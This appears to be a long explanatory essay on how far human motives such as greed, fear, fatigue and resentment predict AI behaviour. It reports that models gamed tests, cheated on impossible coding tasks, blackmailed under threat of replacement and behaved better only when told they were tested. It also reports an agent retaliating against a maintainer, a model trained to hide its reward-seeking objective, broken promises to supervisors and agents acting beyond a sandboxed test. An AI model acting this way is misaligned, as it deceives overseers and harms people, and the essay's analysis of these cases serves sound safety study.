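In similar experiments on cheating, Anthropic gave the model programming tasks that could not be done honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any general method allows. After several failures, the model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists of that kind. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" made cheating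 more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common.

A person in this state would often show it. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model also showed it, with capital letters and a cry of triumph when the tests passed. When they increased "desperate", its cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases it showed no sign of emotion and its reasoning read as composed and methodical. Ruth might notice that Tom was sweating over a set of figures, but she could not tell from the system's calm explanations that it was in a comparable state. Anthropic suggests that developers monitor the vectors directly and look more closely at a model's work when "desperate" or a similar vector spikes.

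None of this shows that the model feels anything, as Anthropic points out. The Decoder reports that critics on social media still accused the company of equating human experience with technical functions. Anthropic answers that "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern that changes what the model does. Someone who refuses to use such words may fail to understand the behaviour.

### Blackmail as a familiar story

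*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) offers an explanation of the blackmail that doesn't involve fear. Language models learn from an enormous record of how people deal with one another, including contracts, threats and ultimatums. On this view, blackmail is an extreme case of ordinary bargaining, in which one side offers to do something, or not to do it, in return for something else. A model that has learned these patterns may produce blackmail when one side has a powerful secret and no other way to get what it wants.

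This reading is compatible with Anthropic's results, because the emotion vectors also came largely from pre-training. The model may have learned from the same stories both how desperate people feel and what they do. This may also explain why the blackmail rates were so high, since blackmail is far more common in fiction than in offices, and a story that mentions a secret affair and a deadline usually uses both in the plot. If the model follows such stories, Ruth's experience of real employees would lead her to underestimate the danger, and a novelist might estimate it more accurately.

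Changing the scenario could help distinguish the two explanations. If the threat of replacement matters most, a model should still look for a way to resist when there is no affair to exploit, but if the shape of the story matters most, resistance should become much rarer once the emails stop reading like a thriller. Blackmail tests alone cannot separate the two explanations because they nearly always include both the threat and the secret.

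### Fear of being caught

Managers also rely on fear to keep people honest, since most employees behave better when they think someone is watching. Until recently, this did not seem to work well on AI models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. In one condition, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of how agents behave. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time without that sentence and 53% of the time with it. For the newer Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

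Fable 5.2 responded to the warning much as a person would. The cause may have been something like fear, or the model may simply have understood better what the testers wanted. The blogger calls the results very tentative, and they come from an artificial task designed to tempt the model. If they hold more widely, a warning might improve the system's behaviour, but if the system knew it was on trial, Ruth would learn little from the trial period about what it would do afterwards.

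### Fatigue without tiredness

People tend to make more mistakes at the end of a long day and fewer after a night's sleep. An AI model's weights do not change as it works, so it uses the same model for its last task of the day as for its first. But during a long task, it has to take more and more text into account. Its instructions, the documents it has read and its own earlier output all stay in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Each new word depends on all of this text, and as it accumulates, the model has more difficulty picking out the relevant parts.

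In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as finding a fact in a long document or copying out a series of words. The models became less reliable as the text grew longer, even though the task became no harder. They also tended to find a fact more easily when the sentences around it were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay, which a tired person would surely prefer. Newer models handle long texts better, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports significant improvements in reasoning over them. But a manager still has reason to treat length as a source of errors.

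A break doesn't relieve this kind of fatigue, because the system resumes with the same text. Starting a new session can help. Suppose Ruth's payment system mishandles 1% of invoices at the start of a session, and each invoice it has already processed adds 0.01 percentage points to that rate. If it handles 400 invoices in one session, she can expect about 12 errors. If it handles them in four sessions of 100, she can expect about 6. The time of day makes no difference. But in a new session, the system also loses whatever it learned in the earlier one, such as a supplier's change of bank account, unless somebody passes that information on.

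Some breakdowns in long tasks have causes other than the length of the text. In Andon Labs' original vending-machine test from 2025, models sometimes forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, then spiralled into bizarre behaviour and rarely recovered. The researchers found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. So Ruth might restart a system after 100 invoices and still see it go wrong after 20. In such cases, the trouble seems to begin with an ordinary mistake that the model then treats as a fact.

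Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved more like a worker watching the clock. Cognition found this when it rebuilt its programming agent, Devin, around the model in September 2025. The model tracked how much of its context window it had used, and it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it judged that it was running out of room. It often made this judgment too early. Cognition's engineers got better results by giving the model access to a much larger window but limiting how much of it the model could use. The model then worked as though it had plenty of room.

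Anthropic's study of emotion vectors offers a possible explanation. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when Sonnet 4.5 noticed how quickly it was using up its token budget. The hurry may therefore have more to do with a deadline than with tiredness. People also rush when they think time is short, so a manager could have predicted the shortcuts if she had known that the model was tracking its token budget. But this deadline would not have appeared on any schedule, and it depended on an estimate that was often wrong.

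### Resentment after a rejection

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required a human to take responsibility for contributions and reserved simple tasks like this one for people who were learning. The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. It accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position, citing details it had looked up about his past work. It later posted an apology.

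Any manager could have predicted that someone might react badly to having work rejected for reasons unrelated to its quality. Greenberg's study suggests that a proper explanation can soften the reaction. Shambaugh did give his reasons, but an explanation is likely to help only if the recipient accepts that the rule is fair.

The agent's instructions make the case harder to interpret. Its operator said anonymously that nobody had told the agent to write the attack. The operator also published the file that described the agent's character, which called it a kind of god of scientific programming. The file included instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down when right, and not to behave obnoxiously. Nobody can confirm the whole account, but if it is accurate, the operator had asked for pride and stubbornness but not for revenge.

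Under the persona selection model, this outcome is not very surprising, because a proud, snubbed programmer is a familiar character and angry posts about maintainers are common online. A manager who had read the file could have guessed that rejection would go badly, but Shambaugh had no way to read it before he replied. Ruth can draw on years of knowing Tom, while people who deal with someone else's agent may know nothing about the character it has been given.

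Anger can apparently also make a model less calculating, as it does people. When Anthropic steered its early version of Sonnet 4.5 moderately towards "angry" in the blackmail scenario, blackmail became more common. With stronger steering, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed the leverage it could have used to save itself.

Human resentment can build up over years. Anthropic found that emotion vectors mainly reflect whatever is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, and do not track its mood over time. So a model insulted on Monday carries nothing over to a new session on Tuesday, unless the insult is in the text it reads then. But many agents, including those built on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, keep notes that they read at the start of each session. An agent that wrote down that a supplier had treated it unfairly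 could read that complaint again every session. The note would not fade over a few months, as a person's anger might, and would remain until someone deleted it.

### The four motives side by side

The table sets out how far a manager's usual expectations carry over to AI systems.

| Motive | AI counterpart | Where the human rule holds | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | Pursuit of a financial target set in the instructions | Targets, losses and weak penalties can encourage lying and collusion | The system gains nothing personally, so a bonus is no incentive and there is no lavish lifestyle to notice |
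| Fear | Resistance to replacement, and in at least one model better behaviour under test | Threats and deadlines can lead to desperate acts | The system may sound calm, and similar-looking models can differ enormously |
| Fatigue | Declining reliability as text accumulates, or haste near a supposed limit | Long tasks bring more errors and shortcuts | Rest does not help, but a fresh session may |
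| Resentment | Retaliation after a rejection or an insult | A perceived slight can provoke an attack | A grievance may vanish with the session or persist unchanged in a file of notes |

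## Habits that training creates and no manager would expect

A manager can start with what she knows about greed, fear, fatigue and resentment when she tries to understand an AI system, even if she has to adjust that knowledge. Training can also produce habits with no obvious human counterpart. These habits are the strongest support for the claim that AI systems have motives unlike human ones, because researchers have traced some of these habits to the rewards that caused them.

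### How a reward becomes a habit

Developers want a model to be helpful, honest or good company, but the reward can only approximate these qualities. Suppose the scoring model, which imitates human raters, gives slightly higher scores to replies that contain a vivid comparison. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so vivid comparisons become more common, even if nobody intended or noticed the difference in scores.

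Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because training acts on it again and again. Say that a certain word appears in one reply in 1,000, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of its appearing by 1.5. After *n* rounds,

new odds = original odds × 1.5ⁿ

The word then appears in 0.8% of replies after 5 rounds, 5.5% after 10 and 77% after 20. These numbers are invented, and developers would probably step in long before round 20. But they would have little reason to notice the habit in the first few rounds, when it is still rare.

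The habit can also spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it. A model uses the same weights in every conversation, so an adjustment made for one kind of conversation can affect the others. Developers also train models on earlier models' replies, which can pass the habit to a model that never received the original reward.

In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to put earning it above every other measure of success. It is hard to know in advance which feature of a model's behaviour will earn the reward.

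### OpenAI's goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using both words as metaphors, whatever the subject. The habit did not look especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI found its cause only after it had grown much stronger in GPT-5.4.

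Most of the goblins came from one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for it, and one of these, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, it therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions explain some of this, since a playful character might well bring up a goblin. OpenAI checked whether training had made it worse by comparing replies to the same task with and without the creatures. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the replies with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

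OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Some of the playful replies that earned high scores mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's replies as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

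In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids any mention of goblins or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

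Comparing replies to the same task gives good evidence that the reward favoured goblins. The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy setting is less direct, because some other change in training could have made goblins more common both with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI says only that its evidence suggests that the habit spread this way, but nobody has offered a better explanation.

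### What a manager could have foreseen

If Ruth ran a customer service team and paid a bonus for being playful, she would expect forced jokes, because people tend to overdo whatever earns them a bonus. She might also expect a popular joke to become a catchphrase, and new staff to pick it up from transcripts of old calls. Everyday psychology could have predicted much of what happened at OpenAI, including some of the spread.

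Folk psychology could not have predicted that OpenAI's model would develop a habit of mentioning goblins. It would also have suggested checking the conversations where the habit was rewarded, much as a manager would watch the staff eligible for a bonus, but a third of the mentions came in conversations where the user had not asked for a nerdy personality. OpenAI's staff knew far more about the training than any manager would, yet they first looked for the words because a colleague had happened to notice them.

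The same process can also produce habits that any manager would recognise, such as flattery. Ruth has met flatterers before and knows not to rely on their praise. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a research review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a study of older models, including GPT-4, which found that replies often got higher ratings when they matched the user's stated view. Training on such ratings can teach a model to flatter people, even when that makes its replies less truthful. In a later study, 11 models approved of what users had done 49% more often than human respondents did.

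Whether a rewarded habit looks strange depends on which feature earns the reward. Agreement pleases nearly everyone, so a manager can guess that a model will learn to agree. A model's overuse of particular words, such as "delve" and "intricate", is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues report that training on human preferences is a plausible cause, but that the exact mechanism is unsettled and few comparable measurements exist for the newest models.

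Good habits can spread as well. OpenAI has reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its behaviour on a range of other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports a similar result with one of OpenAI's openly available models but much weaker results with others. Habits can therefore spread even when training has gone well, but this becomes a problem when developers reward something without knowing it.

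A model's fondness for goblins shows that training can create an inclination that nobody wanted or would have guessed. This habit is harmless, and a manager might reasonably tolerate it. She would worry more about a model that had learned to leave out something important.

### A model that learned to please its examiner

Researchers at Anthropic deliberately created such a model for a 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and repeats the training with a different model.

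The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases in the scoring models used in AI training. According to these documents, scoring models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even when it was unsuitable, and to answers about sport that included a question about which teams the user supported. They gave lower scores to answers to medical questions that included advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so.

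Four teams investigated the finished model without knowing its objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. The three teams with access found the objective, and the one without it failed. Ruth is in a similar position to the team that failed, because she can talk to the system that pays her suppliers but can't look through its training data.

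Someone who sees only the model's answers would find no obvious connection between putting chocolate in an onion soup and advising someone to treat a serious injury at home. Both make sense once the observer knows the model is trying to please an examiner. Dennett's imaginary chess computer, built to prolong its games, would similarly puzzle its opponents until they guessed its aim.

Wanting to please an examiner is a familiar human motive. Many teachers have met students who write whatever the marker seems to like, and a manager has probably worked with someone who does only what appears in his annual appraisal. But to predict how such a person will behave, the manager also has to know what the examiner likes. She can guess this when the examiner is another person. If it is a program that gives higher scores to answers that include chocolate, knowing the motive gives her very little idea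 of what to look for.

In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether the model had learned a general aim or only separate habits. They left five of the biases out of the training that taught the model to exploit them, so it had only read about those five. It exploited them anyway, which suggests it had learned a general aim. But when they trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it learned to exploit the biases it had practised and not the other five.

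When asked about its behaviour, the model admitted its reasons until the researchers trained it not to. In one test, a user asked why it had given a probability both as 3.5% and as odds of 1 in 28, and why it had ended an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. Before this last stage of training, the model answered that scoring models tended to prefer such things. Afterwards, it said the odds were just a helpful way to express probabilities. An employee might give a similarly bland answer whether or not they were hiding a bad habit.

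Automated investigators have also struggled. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that could question the original model, search its training data and examine its activations. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave a similar agent 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and allowed it ten guesses per attempt. It was right 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. Flattery and self-promotion showed up in ordinary conversation and were fairly easy to find, while behaviours that appeared only in particular situations were often harder.

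### Whether ordinary training produces the same motive

Researchers put the strange behaviour into all of these models, so the experiments show how hard such a motive can be to find, but not that it would arise in ordinary training.

A later study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, provides some evidence that it does (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text nearby indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number, and answered 4.

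Such reasoning is not a reliable measure, because a model can act on what it believes about the grader without mentioning it. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded a compact way of writing a loop in a computer program, while OpenAI's leadership preferred the ordinary way. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The measure was

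grader gap = *r*₁ − *r*₂

where *r*₁ is how often a copy wrote compact loops when it believed that the grader liked them, and *r*₂ how often the other copy did so when it believed that the grader disliked them. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

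Højmark and colleagues measured this gap at several stages while a version of OpenAI's o3 was being trained to complete tasks, and found that it tended to grow. When they set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in the same way, the gaps stayed close to zero. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to the grader without making it more obedient in general.

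The same was true of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. Its belief about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept the promise at the late stage than at the early stage.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were not the model customers used. But nobody had tried to make them care about the grader. The result gives a manager another reason to distrust a good record from a trial period, since the system may be honest only while it believes the grader rewards honesty.

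### A love of cats passed on in numbers

The teams that solved the audit relied on the training data, but an effect called subliminal learning shows that even the most careful search of the data would not always reveal what a model had learned.

Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

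Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, repeated the experiment with a Qwen model and 100,000 number sequences from each teacher. Before training, the model named a cat in 8% of its answers to questions about which animal it loved. This rose to 42% after training on numbers from a teacher that loved cats, and to 39% when the teacher's instructions said that it hated them. The numbers had mainly passed on the subject of cats rather than the teacher's opinion of them. This was not true of every trait, since models trained on numbers from teachers that hated owls never named the owl as their favourite.

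A teacher's preference normally passes to a student this way only if both start as copies of the same model. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, shows why. The model's fondness for owls equals *a*, and its tendency to write the number 87 equals *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to love owls raises *a* to 1, which also raises its tendency to write 87 to 1. A student that starts from the same weights must bring *a* + *b* up to 1 to imitate the teacher's numbers. Both weights contribute equally to the sum, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now loves owls half as much as the teacher does, although it copied only numbers. In a different model, the weights behind 87 might have nothing to do with owls, and the student could then copy the numbers without acquiring the preference.

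Researchers have found connections of this kind even in real models, which have billions of weights. Amjith and colleagues cite one case in which making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087". The teacher and student don't always need a shared starting point, either. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions instead of just continuing number sequences.

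A trait can also survive being passed repeatedly from one model to another. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the owl-preferring model had generated. They used that copy's numbers to train another copy, and continued for ten generations. The first teacher mentioned owls every time it was asked to choose an animal. The first student did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of their three starting teachers for giving an unusually large share of replies that consisted only of numbers.

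When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions from the start of each conversation, the tenth-generation students completely stopped mentioning owls, but their activations still showed a shift in the direction associated with a preference for owls. Someone who tested these models without the instructions would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on a training method called LoRA. Many developers use LoRA because it needs less computing power. It leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all the original weights instead. It also depended heavily on the opening instructions. In one set of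 tests, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training. With no instructions, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% measured before training.

If they are right, subliminal learning is too fragile to be a common source of strange motives in commercial systems. It still undermines the assumption that harmless-looking data can only teach harmless things. An inspector could have read every line of the students' training data and found only numbers. Examining how training changed a student's weights may work better, since Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait that way. Ruth would need someone with access to the weights to do this for her.

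### Yudkowsky and Soares on alien drives

Goblins, a taste for chocolate and a love of cats are minor oddities, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think they are signs of something much worse. Carlsmith sets out the argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, roughly as follows.

1. Current methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
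2. What a system with such drives wants most is a world that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So superintelligent systems built with current methods will create a world that people would find worthless.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about strange drives by comparing training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but the desires it gave them had that effect only under the conditions of the time. Once people invented birth control, they could satisfy many of the same desires without having children. A model trained to be helpful might similarly have drives that lead to helpful behaviour only under ordinary conditions. To find out, researchers would have to observe it under unusual conditions.

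*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists many examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologised when a user caught it, and then cheated again in places harder to spot. While playing Minecraft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them from threats. ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions, although it could explain in other conversations why this was harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it may have been pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction, an upbeat tone in users' replies, or, more likely, a mixture of aims too peculiar for anyone to guess.

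The argument that strange drives would lead to a worthless world assumes that a very powerful system would pursue its aims to an extreme. A goal slightly different from what people want may lead to similar results when the system has few options, but to very different results when it can rearrange the world to suit itself. For Ruth, the claim about drives is the important one, because a system could mishandle her invoices without being able to take over the world.

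### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith questions the comparison with evolution. Evolution could not have given our ancestors a direct desire to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. But pre-training teaches a model human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers begin to reward it for anything. Later training can build on those concepts, which makes the finished system's motives more likely to resemble human ones.

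He grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, like a genie who knows what his master means but grants the wish in some other way. ChatGPT's treatment of delusional users looks like an example. The goblins suggest the argument can also fail in another way. GPT-5.1 had certainly learned from human writing what playfulness is, and OpenAI rewarded it for being playful. But the reward also changed how it expressed playfulness, so starting with a human concept does not guarantee human behaviour after training.

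Carlsmith also complains that pessimists treat strange behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe but do not treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that good behaviour is much weaker evidence, since their theory also predicts that systems will behave well most of the time. But if the theory predicts both good and bad behaviour, a list of bad cases does little to support it either, unless those cases are more common or more extreme than a rival theory predicts.

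His next reply is that when models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand. Some were trying to be helpful or finish a task, some had slipped into a recognisable character, and some may have wanted to survive or gain power for its own sake. Writing in late 2025, he knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, though he added that this could change fast.

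More recent incidents mostly fit this description, as far as anyone can tell from the outside. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. Among other things, OpenAI's models made up a citation and tried to use an access key left exposed, either of which an employee in a hurry might do. In 27 other instances during training, an unreleased model summarising its work for a later copy of itself slipped in instructions of its own. Employees don't have later copies of themselves to instruct, so a manager would be unlikely to look for this behaviour, even if the aim turned out to be as ordinary as finishing the job.

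Carlsmith's main reply is that a system can have some strange motives and still be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a system has many drives, at least one will probably be open-ended enough to make more power attractive. Carlsmith answers that this drive would have to outweigh everything that counts against seizing power, including the system's aversion to certain kinds of action and to the consequences of failure. Ruth weighed Tom's need for money against his conscience in the same way.

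The restraints themselves could be a little strange. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts lead to the same behaviour throughout training but differ in some other cases. He points out that two honest people may also disagree about whether a far-fetched example counts as a lie, and we do not conclude that one of them is a liar. If the system refuses to deceive anyone in the situations it meets, it matters little that its concept differs from ours in situations that never arise.

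In his view, small differences matter less here because the system uses the concept to rule out certain actions, not to search for the most schmonest one. Searching for an extreme tends to magnify any flaw in a concept much more than applying a minimum standard does.

Even if the system's concept of honesty exactly matches the human one, strong pressure to reach a goal may lead it to find a method that its scruples don't rule out, such as misleading someone without lying. Its scruples may also be too weak to hold when the stakes are high, or so strong that they make it useless. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems, which will be familiar to managers who set ambitious sales targets.

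He concedes that today's AI systems quite plausibly do have strange motives, which by his own account are harder to predict in new situations. He argues that thorough testing should reveal much of this strangeness, provided the system is not deliberately misleading its testers. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems more intelligent than people, and he wants developers to look for alternatives before they have to.

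Ruth would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose her payment system has never made a false statement in a report, and a supplier asks it to split a large invoice into several smaller ones so that nobody has to approve the total. Every figure in the paperwork would be accurate. If Tom were handling the request, Ruth could predict his reaction by asking herself whether an honest clerk would feel uneasy about it, and she would probably be right. If the system cares about schmonesty, she may get the wrong answer by relying on her own sense of honesty, and she would have to test the system on a split invoice to find out.

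## How well people predict what AI systems will do

The fourth step of the argument is that people do not anticipate how AI motives differ from human ones. OpenAI's goblins fit this claim, but they became famous because they were surprising, and nobody keeps a list of AI habits that turned out as expected. A fairer test is to collect people's forecasts first and check them afterwards. Researchers have done this on a large scale for AI capabilities. There is less evidence on whether people can foresee what AI systems are inclined to do, and it is mostly indirect.

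### Forecasts of ability

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies what people conclude about a language model from a single answer. Respondents first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. They use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule people follow to get from one question and the model's answer to a belief about how the model will do on another question.

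For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing an AI system's answer to one question did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When their estimates did change, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. According to that model, a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change what people expected on a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect their view of the system's arithmetic. Wrong answers also influenced people more than right ones.

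These would be sensible inferences about a person. Someone who can work out how a household divides extra income between spending and saving must have learned arithmetic. Someone who knows what Hume thought morality is based on can surely tell that stabbing a man is worse than taking away a child's games. People's abilities cluster because people learn things in a certain order and use the same skills for many tasks. Vafa and colleagues compare their respondents' reasoning to the way people judge one another's expertise, though they did not ask the respondents to explain their answers.

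Llama-2, a model Meta released in 2023, did not fit any of these expectations. Its largest version answered the economics question correctly but got a line of arithmetic wrong. It answered the question about Hume's views correctly but failed the one about the stabbing. It correctly tracked football players who swapped positions in one question but not in another with almost the same wording.

Because of such gaps, a better model can do worse in practice. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two systems for reading invoices. The first reads only printed invoices, while the second also reads bad handwriting. Neither can read a table that runs over two pages. Ruth sees the first system fail on handwriting, so she gives it only 100 printed invoices without long tables, and it makes no mistakes. She sees the second read bad handwriting and assumes it can read anything, so she gives it the same 100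 invoices plus 100 handwritten ones and 100 with long tables. It makes 100 mistakes, although it is at least as good as the first system on every invoice. Vafa and colleagues prove that people's choices can reverse the ranking in this way for any two models, as long as one can answer everything the other can and neither is always right or always wrong.

To estimate how much this matters, they scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers:

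score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the answer will be right. α sets how much wrong answers count. When α is 1, the score suits someone who uses the model whenever she thinks it more likely to be right than wrong. When α is 99, it suits someone who uses the model only if she is at least 99% sure. The researchers averaged the results over many pairs of questions and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. These are the scores of four of the models.

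| Model | Used when 50% sure | Used when 95% sure | Used when 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. A score of 0.38 means they gave those answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. A stronger model can increase this misplaced confidence, because people see it succeed more often and then expect it to succeed on questions it will get wrong.

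However, the differences between models at the 99% threshold are tiny, and the researchers did not observe people choosing tasks for GPT-4. They estimated people's confidence with the small language model they had trained on the survey, whose respondents did not know which system they were judging. The firmer finding is that people were too confident in every model's wrong answers.

All these models are now several generations old, and there is little reason to expect the same failures from current ones. Newer models still seem to be uneven in their abilities. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. He also finds it increasingly difficult to tell exactly how capable AI is as it surpasses people in more respects. But people may have become better at judging it. Vafa and colleagues expected the human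 generalisation function to change with experience, so their study is best read as a record of how people judged language models when the technology was new.

### From abilities to scruples

Predicting what an AI system can do is different from predicting its motives. Ruth could learn exactly which invoices her system misreads and still have no idea what it would do if a supplier asked it to get around a rule. Evans's survey came closer to testing predictions of motive, and the results of the insecure-code experiment surprised the other researchers surveyed. But the survey was small and concerned one unusual kind of training.

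The way professionals set up their tests also gives some idea of what they expect. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was running cybersecurity tests with internet access switched on and some safeguards switched off. Its *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Some of the AI agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests. It may have considered the danger beforehand and thought it small, but it evidently did not expect anything so serious.

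Developers do not claim to predict what AI systems will do much better than other people can. Pachocki says that OpenAI's large training runs are essentially experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization".

People may also assume that someone who has one scruple will have others, as they do with abilities. If Tom refuses to lie to a supplier, Ruth will probably trust him not to read his colleagues' private files either. Pachocki describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents did not try to manipulate people but did act outside their task and against the spirit of the values they had learned. An employee might also keep one rule and break others, but a manager who saw him scrupulously keep the first would usually worry less about the rest. In the incident at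 AISI, a model from another developer did try to manipulate someone.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Suppose Ruth asks Tom whether it would be wrong to split an invoice to avoid an approval, and he says yes. She would take this as some evidence that he wouldn't do it. She probably couldn't tell if he were lying, but his answer is still evidence as long as clerks who would refuse to split the invoice call it wrong more often than clerks who would split it. If nine in ten of the first group and six in ten of the second call it wrong, Tom's answer multiplies the odds that he would refuse by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5.

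There is reason to expect a difference with a person, because the conscience that makes Tom call something wrong also makes him uncomfortable about doing it. AISI's incident let researchers check whether the same connection exists in AI systems.

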